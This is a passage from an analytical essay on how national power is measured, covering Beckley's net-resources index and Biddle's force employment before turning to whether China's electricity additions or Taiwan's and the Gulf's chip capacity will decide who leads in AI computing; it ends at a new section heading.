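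Beckley argues that GDP and CINC measure gross resources, while a state can use only what is left after it has paid its costs. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion among scholars, he objects that GDP ignores what a state must spend on policing, defence and public services. A billion poor farmers produce a great deal in total, but they eat most of it, so GDP makes China and India look stronger than they are. GDP per person is a rough guide to how much a country has to spare.

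If Y is GDP and P is population, the measure is

Y × (Y / P) = Y² / P

Of two countries with the same GDP, the one with fewer people scores higher. The opposite is true for CINC, because two of its six components count people directly and a third counts soldiers.

Beckley tested the idea on long rivalries in which one side had more gross resources and the other had more net resources. He compared Britain with China from 1839 to 1911, Japan with China from 1874 to 1945, Germany with Russia from 1891 to 1917, and the United States with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. China had a huge economy in the nineteenth century but lost the Opium Wars to Britain and later a war to Japan. Germany defeated Russia in the First World War. In the 1980s, CINC ranked the Soviet Union above the United States, a few years before the Soviet Union broke up.

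Rivalries of this kind are the right ones to examine, because a case where both measures favour the same side cannot show which measure is better. But there are only four of them, China appears in two, and some of the outcomes are unclear. Japan won many battles in China but lost the war in 1945, mainly to the United States. Germany beat Russia but lost to Britain, France and the United States a few months later.

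Beckley also used larger samples, and reported that his measure picked the winners of wars and lesser disputes more often than GDP or CINC. The blogger thirdwave reran the analysis of wars with Beckley's data in *The Power of Nations Code*. That version expresses each side's figure as a fraction of the two sides' total, as in the capability ratio. The fraction for CINC explained 7 percent of the variation in whether the attacker won, compared with 12 percent for GDP and 26 percent for Beckley's measure. The side with the higher score on Beckley's measure won 107 of 141 cases, or 76 percent.

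The attackers won 99 of the 141 cases, so always predicting that the attacker would win would have been right 70 percent of the time. Beckley's measure was right in only eight more cases. This comparison is a little harsh on the measure, because someone predicting a future war between two rivals does not know who will attack, and attackers win often partly because they choose weak targets. Where the attacker lost, the measure correctly favoured the defender in 25 of 42 cases, only slightly better than a coin toss. The data also have a separate row for each attacker and target, so one large war can count several times.

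### Why multiply?

A more basic objection is that the formula is arbitrary. The argument about costs implies that a country's population should count against it to some extent, but not that one should multiply GDP by GDP per person rather than, say, by the square root of GDP per person. Suppose one country has a billion people and a GDP of $10,000 per person, and another has 100 million people and a GDP of $40,000 per person. Their GDPs are $10 trillion and $4 trillion. The smaller country leads by 1.6 to 1 on Beckley's measure, but the larger one leads by 1.25 to 1 with the square root.

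One could also subtract the costs directly. *The Balance of Power and War* describes surplus domestic product, a measure that Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed in 2020. It is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population alive at the barest level. If that costs $1,000 per person per year, the large country has $9 trillion left over and the small one has $3.9 trillion. The two measures start from the same idea but rank the two countries differently, which matters most when comparing a populous middle-income country with a smaller rich one.

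Beckley can reply that the formula should be judged by whether it works, and that he took it from Bairoch. Using an existing formula makes it less likely that he fitted it to the results. The margins it gives are still imprecise, so it is better evidence of who leads when one side is far ahead than when the two are close.

The political scientist Mark Souva later built a yearly measure of military power from the weapons that states possess. Warships and aircraft are closer to the fighting than steel or GDP, and a state that has bought them has already converted some of its resources into military power. But such a measure is less informative about a long war, in which a country can switch its factories to making weapons it did not have at the start, as the United States did after 1941.

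### In defence of simple measures

Simple measures have advantages over a machine-learned score. Anyone can work out Beckley's measure from two published numbers, and the blogger needed only a few dozen lines of code to check it. If a result looks wrong, a reader can find the reason, such as China's steel or the misprint in the figure for Russia's army. A simple formula also has little room for overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in past data for lasting patterns. Beckley's has no weights that could have been tuned to fit two centuries of wars.

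Carroll and Kenkel tested their model on disputes it had not been trained on, which addresses much of the worry about overfitting. But those disputes came from the same two centuries as the training data, so the model may be less accurate on future ones. When researchers divide past cases at random, a model that forecasts a dispute in 1910 may have been trained on disputes from 1950. A real forecaster has no data from later years, and the relation between resources and victory can change. Steel output, for example, was a good sign of a country's capacity to make weapons in 1940 but is a poor one now.

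The best measure therefore depends on its use. The DOE score is better for a historian who needs to control for the balance of power in a study of past disputes. For an argument about who will lead in 20 years, a simple measure is easier to project and its assumptions are easier to dispute, but its forecasts need wide margins of error.

### How armies use what they have

Every measure so far counts what a country has. The American military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that this leaves out much of what decides battles. In *Military Power* (2004), he wrote that the standard measures of capability were "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) recounts that he sorted existing explanations of victory into those based on numbers, superior technology, and force employment, meaning the doctrine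 and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons.

Biddle argued in *Military Power* that how armies use their forces (force employment) has become steadily more important since 1900 because weapons have become more lethal. Soldiers who cross open ground in view of modern guns die, however many of them there are. An army survives by spreading out, taking cover, hiding its positions, and firing artillery to pin down the enemy while small groups advance. These tactics are hard to learn, and not every army manages them.

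Better technology then affects some opponents far more than others. Suppose a new weapon raises the share of exposed targets an attacker destroys from 40 to 80 percent. An army with 90 percent of its vehicles exposed would lose 72 percent of all its vehicles instead of 36 percent. An army with 5 percent exposed would lose 4 percent instead of 2. A measure that gives the new weapon a fixed value will badly misstate its effect on at least one of these armies.

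Biddle applied this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with very few losses. According to a reader's notes on *Military Power*, he argued that the coalition's tanks, sensors and guided bombs, which many observers credited for the result, were devastating because Iraqi units were exposed, poorly hidden and tactically rigid. Against a skilful opponent, the same weapons would have achieved far less. Superior numbers can fail in the same way. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, which he also examined, British armoured divisions attacked in Normandy with far more tanks than the Germans and control of the air, but a deep German defence stopped them.

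These cases show that numbers and technology are not sufficient for victory. The claim that force employment matters more than size is stronger, and a review of *Military Power* (2005) describes Biddle's theory more cautiously, as giving force employment as big a role as numbers and technology. The theory is also about land battles, not national power. In March 1918, another of Biddle's cases, German troops with excellent infantry tactics broke through the British lines in France, but Germany lost the war by November to countries with more men, food and steel. Skill may decide a battle between roughly matched sides, but resources determine how many such battles a state can lose without losing the war.

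The wars that fit CINC and GDP worst are often those in which a large state could not bring its resources to the battlefield. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, points out that comparing total resources assumes each state will mobilise everything it has, and ignores readiness and the ability to send forces abroad. Its examples are the Russo-Japanese War, the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 and the war in Ukraine. The United States was far richer than the Taliban, but it was never going to commit its whole economy to that war.

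Biddle's factor might explain part of the success of Beckley's index. Dispersed fighting requires a lot of skill from junior officers and ordinary soldiers, and rich countries usually have more educated recruits and more money to train them. GDP per person could then predict victory partly because it correlates with skill, and not only because it shows how much a country has to spare. The link is loose, since North Vietnam was very poor and its troops were expert at hiding and dispersing.

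Military skill is much harder to measure than equipment. Analysts can count an army's tanks from satellite images in peacetime, but they cannot be sure how well the crews will use them until they fight. Crediting the winner's superior tactics after the fact would explain any outcome, as would attributing every victory to morale. Biddle reduced this risk by describing the tactics in detail, so that others can look for them in an army's training before a war.

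## The electricity gap between China and the United States

CINC weights energy use the same as each of five other resources. Several prominent people in the AI debate give electricity far more weight, and some expect it to decide whether China or the United States leads.

### The claim and the people who make it

The phrase "electron gap" comes from OpenAI's policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) and refers to the difference in how much generating capacity China and the United States add each year. China added 429 GW in 2024, a third of total US capacity. OpenAI concluded from the history of America's railways, power grid and broadband networks that "Infrastructure is destiny". In a footnote, it credited the idea that nations succeed by harnessing their resources to Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which explains the fortunes of continents largely by geography.

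A month later Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office to recommend a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year (Lehane, 2025). He compared the 429 GW that China had added with the 51 GW added in the United States. He also described the 51 GW as 12 percent of global growth. It is about 12 percent of China's additions, and cannot also be 12 percent of the world's, because the world total would then be smaller than China's alone.

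The most careful version of the argument is *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS called electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, and therefore on American dominance in AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, went further in November 2025, warning that "China is going to win the AI race". He cited lower energy costs and looser regulation, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has predicted China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power.

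Commentators in both countries repeated the argument in 2026. *China Is Outbuilding America's AI Future* (Bolt, 2026), published on a conservative American website, called electricity generation crucial to dominance in AI. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) compared the United States to a barrel, which holds only as much as its shortest stave allows, and called electricity the short stave. In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, the economist Andy Xie (2026) argued that AI models are becoming a commodity like steel, so the country with the cheapest electricity will sell AI at the lowest price.

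Most of these speakers have something to gain. OpenAI asked the government for faster permits, loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and use of the Defense Production Act to get turbines and transformers sooner. That law can put one buyer's orders ahead of others. OpenAI also funded the CSIS paper, as CSIS acknowledges. Nvidia sells more chips when data centres open sooner. Musk owns an AI company that needs power quickly and runs another company that sells batteries and solar equipment. Chinese state media have their own reasons to report American weakness. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a good reason to check the figures.

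The argument has four premises:

1. China adds far more electricity each year than the United States.
2. American firms are short of electricity for AI, and Chinese firms are not.
3. China can turn its extra electricity into more compute, or into cheaper compute.
4. The country with more or cheaper compute will lead in AI.

The conclusion is that China will overtake the United States unless Americans build power stations much faster.

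### What 429 gigawatts produces

Capacity is the most that a power station can produce at one moment. Solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines stop in calm weather, so the useful figure is average output:

Average output = capacity × share of the maximum produced over a year

According to the Delaware Valley Journal, an American news site, 83 percent of China's new capacity in 2024 was wind and solar, and 54 GW was coal and gas. The table combines these figures with the wind-solar split in China's official statistics and the rough shares that Chinese plants achieved that year.

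| Source | Capacity added in 2024 (GW) | Share of maximum | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 278 | 14% | 39 |
| Wind | 79 | 24% | 19 |
| Coal and gas | 54 | 50% | 27 |
| Hydro, nuclear and other | 18 | 40% | 7 |
| Total | 429 | | 92 |

So the 429 GW could supply about 90 GW around the clock. Actual generation appears to have grown by less, partly because new solar and wind farms replaced some output from coal plants. China generated over 10,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, according to Reuters, and 10,600 TWh in 2025, according to Yew and Wen. The increase was therefore at most 600 TWh, or 68 GW on average.

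The American figure also falls when converted to average output. CSIS counts 30 GW of new solar and 5 GW of new wind in 2024, and much of the rest was batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it. The 51 GW therefore produces roughly 10 GW on average. The conversion cuts both countries' figures by about four-fifths, so China still adds about nine times as much as the United States.

AI uses little electricity by comparison. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of estimates from an American research group, puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. China's additions in one year could have run all of them three times over. Figures for whole countries usually cover all data centres, not only those used for AI. Most of the national figures below are from Li, and the lower Chinese forecast is a consultancy's estimate quoted by Reuters.

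| | Recent use (TWh) | Share of national electricity | Forecast for 2030 (TWh) | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 170 (2025) | 1.6% | 479 to 800 | about 3 to 6% |
| United States | 192 (2024) | 4.7% | 649 | 11.8% |

Even on the higher forecast, Chinese data centres would need about 630 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, roughly the amount by which China's total generation grew in 2025 alone. In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, Ma cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that AI in China through 2030 will need only 1 to 5 percent of the power the country added over the past five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent in the United States.

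American data centres would need about 460 TWh more, a tenth of what the country generates now. That is a large increase for a country whose electricity use has barely grown since 2007, but CSIS notes that American consumption rose by about 800 TWh between 1982 and 1991.

China is not building most of this capacity for AI, either. Reuters reports that Chinese demand for electricity has grown faster than GDP in each of the past five years, as factories switch from burning fuel to using electricity and drivers switch to electric cars. The electron gap therefore mostly measures how fast Chinese industry is growing and electrifying.

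### Electricity costs far less than chips

Xie's argument depends on electricity being the "dominant cost component" of AI services. One can test this by comparing a year's electricity for a chip with a year's depreciation, the value the chip loses as it ages:

Electricity per year = power in kilowatts × 8,760 hours × price per kilowatt-hour

Depreciation per year = purchase cost ÷ years of use

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the Stargate campus OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW, or at least $33,000 per kilowatt. Epoch AI estimates that chips use about 40 percent of a site's power, so a chip that draws 0.8 kilowatts needs about 2 kilowatts once its share of the memory, networking and cooling is included. That chip's share of the campus costs about $67,000, or about $13,400 a year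 if the owner writes it off over five years. American industry paid an average of 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in late 2025, while a data centre in one of China's subsidised computing hubs paid about 5.6 cents, according to an analysis by Weijin Research that Ma translated.

| Per chip, per year | At the American price | At the Chinese price |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $1,600 | $980 |
| Depreciation | $13,300 | $13,300 |
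| Electricity's share of the total | 11% | 7% |

For the same chip, China's cheaper power would save about $600 a year, or 4 percent of the total. This result does not depend much on the assumptions. If half the money were spent on buildings that last for decades, depreciation on the other half would still be about four times the electricity bill. Lehane's figures, $500 billion for 10 GW, work out to $50,000 per kilowatt, which makes electricity's share even smaller. Electricity would have to cost about 76 cents per kilowatt-hour to match the depreciation in the table. Electricity is essential to running the chips, but its price has little effect on the total cost, as was true of coal in most British factories.

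Xie may be right that models are becoming a commodity, but that would not make the chips cheap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy. This could happen if chips become very cheap or last much longer, but their cost would have to fall by nearly 90 percent before electricity made up half the total.

Delay costs far more than electricity. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026), a report on America's power shortage by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites Huang's estimate that each quarter's delay in opening a 1 GW data centre loses about $10 billion in revenue. A year's electricity for such a site costs about $0.8 billion at the American price. Huang sells the equipment and has reason to exaggerate, but even a tenth of that loss would exceed the year's power bill. This explains why Musk's company xAI rented gas generators on trailers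 for its Memphis data centre, although they cost far more to run than a large power plant. The electron gap matters mainly because it might affect how soon chips can start working.

### How inefficient chips cancel cheap power

The comparison above assumed the same chip in both countries. But American export controls stop Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's best chips, and the government in Beijing encourages data centres to use Chinese ones. What matters is then the electricity cost of each operation, meaning one calculation:

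Electricity cost per operation = energy per operation × price of energy

Weijin Research compared two systems from 2025. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 used 0.81 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, built with the Chinese company's own chips, used 1.87, or 2.3 times as much. With the prices above, the ratio of the Chinese cost to the American one is

(1.87 × 5.6) ÷ (0.81 × 9.1) ≈ 1.42

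The electricity for each operation therefore cost about 40 percent more in China, even though power was cheaper there. The translated article says at one point that China spends 140 percent more, but by its own figures the Chinese cost was 140 percent of the American cost, as Ma's summary states.

The result depends heavily on the price of power. Below 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Huawei system would have been cheaper to run. Some solar farms in western China sell their output for 0.19 yuan, or about 3 cents, per kilowatt-hour, though a data centre also has to pay for delivery and for power at night. The Weijin estimate also left out the extra cooling that inefficient chips need, which would raise the Chinese cost. Either way, electricity is only a small part of the total cost. A 42 percent higher electricity bill would add about 4 or 5 percent to the yearly cost of the chip in the table.

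Abundant power still helps China compensate for less efficient chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, pointed out in 2025 that a country without a power shortage can sensibly accept such chips and connect more of them. The CloudMatrix used 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's system and delivered about 1.7 times the compute. A data centre operator waiting years for a grid connection in Virginia could not do the same. The argument holds only if China has enough chips to connect.

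### Eastern Data, Western Computing

China has already tried to turn cheap power into compute on a large scale. Most Chinese internet users live in the east, while much of the spare wind and solar power is in the west. Planners judged that it would be cheaper to send data west through fibre-optic cables than to send electricity east. In 2021 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to move work that can wait, such as training models or storing files, to data centres in the west and keep services that need a quick response near their users.

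According to *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, building and running a data centre in the west costs 50 to 70 percent as much as in the east, partly because the climate is cooler and solar power can be less than half the price. *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026), published on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's website, reports that 633 large data centres had opened under the programme by 2024.

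Some of the western ones, however, use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. The government's goal was more than 60 percent. The Strategist gives several reasons:

- Remote regions lacked the fibre-optic cables to move large amounts of data quickly, so operators had to pay more for transmission.
- Running a model for users usually requires a fast response, so companies kept that work in the east.
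- The centres struggled to find skilled workers and local customers.
- Officials in many provinces subsidised data centres to raise local GDP and their own standing, whether or not anyone had asked for them. President Xi Jinping complained publicly about provinces all rushing into the same industries.
- The centres use chip systems that follow different standards, which makes it hard to combine them into one network.

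Distance alone is probably a minor obstacle. Light travels through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away takes about 20 milliseconds, a delay that a chatbot's users would hardly notice. The shortages of cables and customers are bigger problems. Guaranteed access to cheap power may even have made things worse by giving local officials a reason to build data centres without a customer in mind.

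The figures for idle centres cover only some of the programme's sites, and companies are still investing. Li reports that in August 2026 two cities in Inner Mongolia signed 13 projects with technology and energy firms, worth 136.1 billion yuan (about $20 billion). The government has told operators to reach at least 60 percent utilisation and barred new large centres in cities where existing ones are less than half used.

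Western China also wastes some of its cheap power. In the first half of 2025, Chinese grid operators turned away 6.6 percent of the available solar power, up from 3.9 percent a year earlier, and in Tibet they turned away 34 percent. China's data centres still get about 70 percent of their electricity from coal. China is building more long-distance transmission lines to fix this, but the programme is good evidence that a region can have cheap electricity and data centres and still produce little useful computing.

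### The American shortage is real

There is much better evidence that American companies cannot get enough power quickly. CSIS reports that new data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster, wait up to seven years for power. According to the magazine Works in Progress, the median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Gas turbine manufacturers are sold out past 2028. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in rich countries, and waiting times for important grid components have doubled in three years.

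Chips have stood idle as a result. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that the company was short of power, not chips, and that chips would sit unused without a powered building to put them in. Liu reports that in September 2026, after regulators blocked a permit for the gas pipeline to a New Mexico data centre, the cloud company Oracle warned the developer that it would delay payments if the site did not open on time in 2028. Liu also quotes a forecast from the bank Morgan Stanley that American data centres will be 70 GW short of power in 2028, or 33 GW short after counting the power plants that companies are building on site. An earlier Morgan Stanley estimate was 44 GW. These forecasts measure how far plans exceed supply, so part of the shortfall will come from projects that would not have been finished anyway.

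Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. Texas, which also has many new data centres, saw a much smaller increase. Between 2020 and 2025, retail prices often rose less in the states with the most data centres than in the country as a whole, because those states' grids had spare capacity and could spread fixed costs over more sales. Prices are therefore weaker evidence of a shortage than the waiting times.

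The United States has a shortage despite its roughly 1,300 GW of generating capacity. Planners have to know how much of that capacity will be available on the hottest or coldest day. The grid operator PJM, which serves Virginia and its neighbours, counts 95 percent of a nuclear plant's capacity, 84 percent of a coal plant's, 78 percent of a gas plant's, 34 percent of an onshore wind farm's and 13 percent of a solar farm's. At those rates, a 1 GW data centre needs about 1.3 GW of new gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar panels, unless batteries make up the difference. As solar and wind farms replaced coal plants, the capacity that planners could count on stayed flat. Works in Progress concludes that the problem is the long queue to connect new plants and data centres to the grid, not an energy shortage as such.

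Companies can get round a queue for grid connections more easily than a lack of energy, and they have begun to build their own power plants beside their data centres. SemiAnalysis counts firm orders for 75 GW of such equipment for American AI, including 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026. But only about 3 GW of American data centre capacity will run this way by the end of 2026, so most of the ordered equipment will not be in use by then. xAI had earlier used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, and it has since installed eight generators in Mississippi that are made from aircraft engines.

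Data centres could also use less power when the grid is busiest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, equivalent to switching off for about 22 hours, would free 76 GW on the existing grid. Operators have been slow to do this because training runs need steady power, though OpenAI says it is designing systems that can pause at short notice. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will "probably" keep up with demand, mainly because a company that can afford the chips can afford the power. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the queues have not stopped the growth.

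### China's shortage is of chips

In China, the scarce input is AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against about 6 million from Nvidia. Huawei's main chip this year, the Ascend 950, has about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Together, the gaps in chip output and in performance relative to the B300 imply that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia.

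Huawei's chips need little power by Chinese standards. If each chip needed 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a year's production would draw 3 GW, while China's average electricity generation rose by about 90 GW in 2024. At the same rate, Nvidia's 6 million chips would need 12 GW, and probably more because its newest chips draw more power. Average generation in the United States rose by only about 10 GW in 2024, and that had to cover every use. Not all of Nvidia's chips go to American sites, but this rough comparison explains why the United States is short of power and China is short of chips.

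*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has admitted it cannot keep up with demand. American export controls limit its output by denying its manufacturer, SMIC, the machines that make the densest chips. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Epoch AI considers this memory the main bottleneck and does not expect Chinese factories to make enough of it for Huawei to catch up by 2030. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then.

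*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes how Chinese designers are replacing Nvidia in Chinese servers. Li visited a new centre in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made processors, which could serve 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand for AI text if used for nothing else. Reuters quotes an analyst who expects the supply of China's less powerful chips to exceed demand by 2028, which seems to conflict with Huawei's present shortage. Both could be true if companies want chips for training but can only get ones suited to running models.

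Power shortages in the United States would not come close to erasing its lead in chips. If half of the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 sat without power, the other half would still provide about 12 times as much compute as all of Huawei's. Xie's observation that Chinese models have nearly caught up also counts against the electricity theory. If Chinese laboratories have nearly caught up with far less compute, then neither compute nor the electricity behind it decided how good their models were.

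### What the evidence supports for each country

The evidence supports the claim that electricity is a binding constraint in the United States now, although the shortage is more of connections and equipment at particular sites than of energy. The evidence does not show that the constraint will last as long as the power stations that OpenAI wants the government to support. A reactor started today would take six years or more to build, according to CSIS. Chips could become the scarce input again well before then if most of the 75 GW of on-site equipment arrives or grid operators shorten their queues. Local opposition could instead prolong the electricity constraint. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) names the election of a new governor in Texas in November 2026 as a new source of uncertainty for projects there.

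The evidence from China supports only the claims that electricity matters and is necessary for leadership in AI. Chinese companies have more electricity than their chips can use, so it is not sufficient, and nothing so far suggests that it determines which country leads.

That could change if China obtained far more chips, either because its factories solved the memory problem or because the United States relaxed its export controls. China could then start using them quickly, while American companies were still waiting for grid connections. The electron gap is best understood as an advantage China would have in that situation.

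The electricity gap would also matter more if AI kept growing at its present rate. Horton (2026), a former British energy official, calculates in *AI is going to run out of power* that American AI data centres would need 500 GW by 2035 if the growth projected for 2025 to 2030 continued. That is more electricity than all American customers buy today. On-site gas and clever scheduling could not supply it without a national building programme, and the ability to add hundreds of gigawatts a year would become a large advantage. But ten years of such growth is a big assumption, and the companies would first need to find the money for the chips.

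## Taiwan, the Gulf and the location of AI computing

China's AI companies are short of chips, and most of the world's best AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Many writers therefore treat location as the deciding factor in AI. They usually focus on Taiwan and on the Persian Gulf, where rich states with plenty of natural gas want to house the chips.

### How much chip making is in Taiwan

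Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California and pays TSMC to make them. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at more than 90 percent, but Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, at 62 percent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) gives TSMC 69.9 percent of foundry revenue in 2025, up from 64.4 percent in 2024.

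Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity differ mainly because people define "advanced" differently. Chip makers label each generation by a size in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer. Evertiq reports that in 2023 Taiwan had 68 percent of the world's capacity for chips of 16 nanometres and below, and nearly 80 percent at about 7 nanometres and below. The higher figures are the relevant ones for AI because AI chips come from the newer generations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

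*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), names Japan, the Netherlands and the United States as the producers of the most sophisticated equipment for these factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Taiwan therefore cannot make an advanced chip alone. It also relies on foreign chip designs and on South Korea for memory, according to Haver Analytics.

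### Where the computing is

Most of the chips go from Taiwan to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The European Union has less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, counts 32 countries with data centres suited to advanced AI and more than 150 with none.

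The Chinese figure is the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because China publishes little about them. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, but the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power.

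Some rankings count planned data centres along with existing ones. Voronoi (2025), a chart-publishing site, ranks the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s. Stanford HAI counted only 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the whole world, so the ranking almost certainly includes unbuilt data centres.

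A country that hosts chips does not necessarily control them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and many of their customers use it from abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where companies are headquartered from where they produce. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither headquarters nor production in a country is enough to give its government control.

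Hosting data centres still gives a government some power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that it can tax, inspect and regulate them, and they compare a group of host countries to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. One weakness of the comparison is that oil exporters own the oil they withhold, while a data centre's owner replaces its chips every three to six years, usually with chips from Taiwan. A host that cut off its customers might not get the next delivery.

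### Advantages from nature and advantages people built

Some advantages of location come from nature and cannot be reproduced elsewhere, such as the position of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, or Finland's cold winters, which Abu Dhabi lacks. People created other advantages, which can be copied elsewhere, at least in part.

Taiwan built its position in chip making almost entirely through policy, investment and accumulated skill, despite having frequent earthquakes and importing nearly all its fuel. In 1976 its government licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. In 1987 it put up nearly half the money to found TSMC. Decades of investment followed, and engineers used what they learned from making each generation of chips to build the next.

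The strait between Taiwan and China is a natural feature that matters a great deal to any war over the island, but it has nothing to do with why the chip factories are there.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a financial model to compare natural and built advantages for data centres. The model estimates that a 100-megawatt site in the United States is worth about $10 billion over twelve years. The table gives the loss in value from several changes.

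| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

A year's delay costs about nine times as much as a hot climate. Delay depends mostly on permits and grid connections, which governments control. The typical project takes 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The UAE is fast because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. These are rough medians from public data, and the UAE figure dates from before the war with Iran, but the gap between the UAE and Germany is too large to be caused by the method alone.

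### Moving chip factories to Arizona

Governments have tried to copy Taiwan's advantage in chipmaking, and their efforts provide evidence of how quickly it can move. In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona that would open in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the opening to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, but it began volume production at the end of 2024. By March 2025 TSMC had raised its planned American investment to $165 billion, and the American government had awarded it $6.6 billion in grants.

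TSMC's first Arizona factory works, but it is small. TSMC originally planned for it to make 20,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips). All of TSMC's factories together could make about 1.4 million a month in 2024. The Arizona factory also makes 4-nanometre chips, while Taiwan began producing more advanced 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. When the factory made its first wafer for Nvidia's leading AI chip in October 2025, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan to be finished, because TSMC joins processors to their memory there.

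TSMC's other foreign factories are less ambitious. It built one in Kumamoto, Japan, in under three years, but for older kinds of chip. One in Dresden, Germany, also for older kinds, was due to open in 2027.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than time to making AI chips in America. Haver Analytics reports that American factories for older chips cost about 10 percent more to build than Taiwanese ones, and up to 35 percent more to run. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) gives an illustration in which Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 that costs its suppliers about $5,000 to make. If the same 35 percent applied to that chip, making it in America would add $1,750, or about 4 percent of the selling price. Nvidia's customers already pay far more than that to get chips sooner.

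Forecasts of the shift appear to have been roughly right. The research firm TrendForce predicted in Taipei Times (2023) that Taiwan's share of chips at 7 nanometres and below would fall from 80 percent to 66 percent by 2026. The 62 percent in Insurance Journal is close to that, though the two figures may cover different chips. Evertiq reports a forecast that the American share of advanced capacity, at 16 nanometres and below, will rise from 12 percent in 2023 to 17 percent in 2027, or little more than one percentage point a year, after a very large public and private effort.

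### The case for the Gulf

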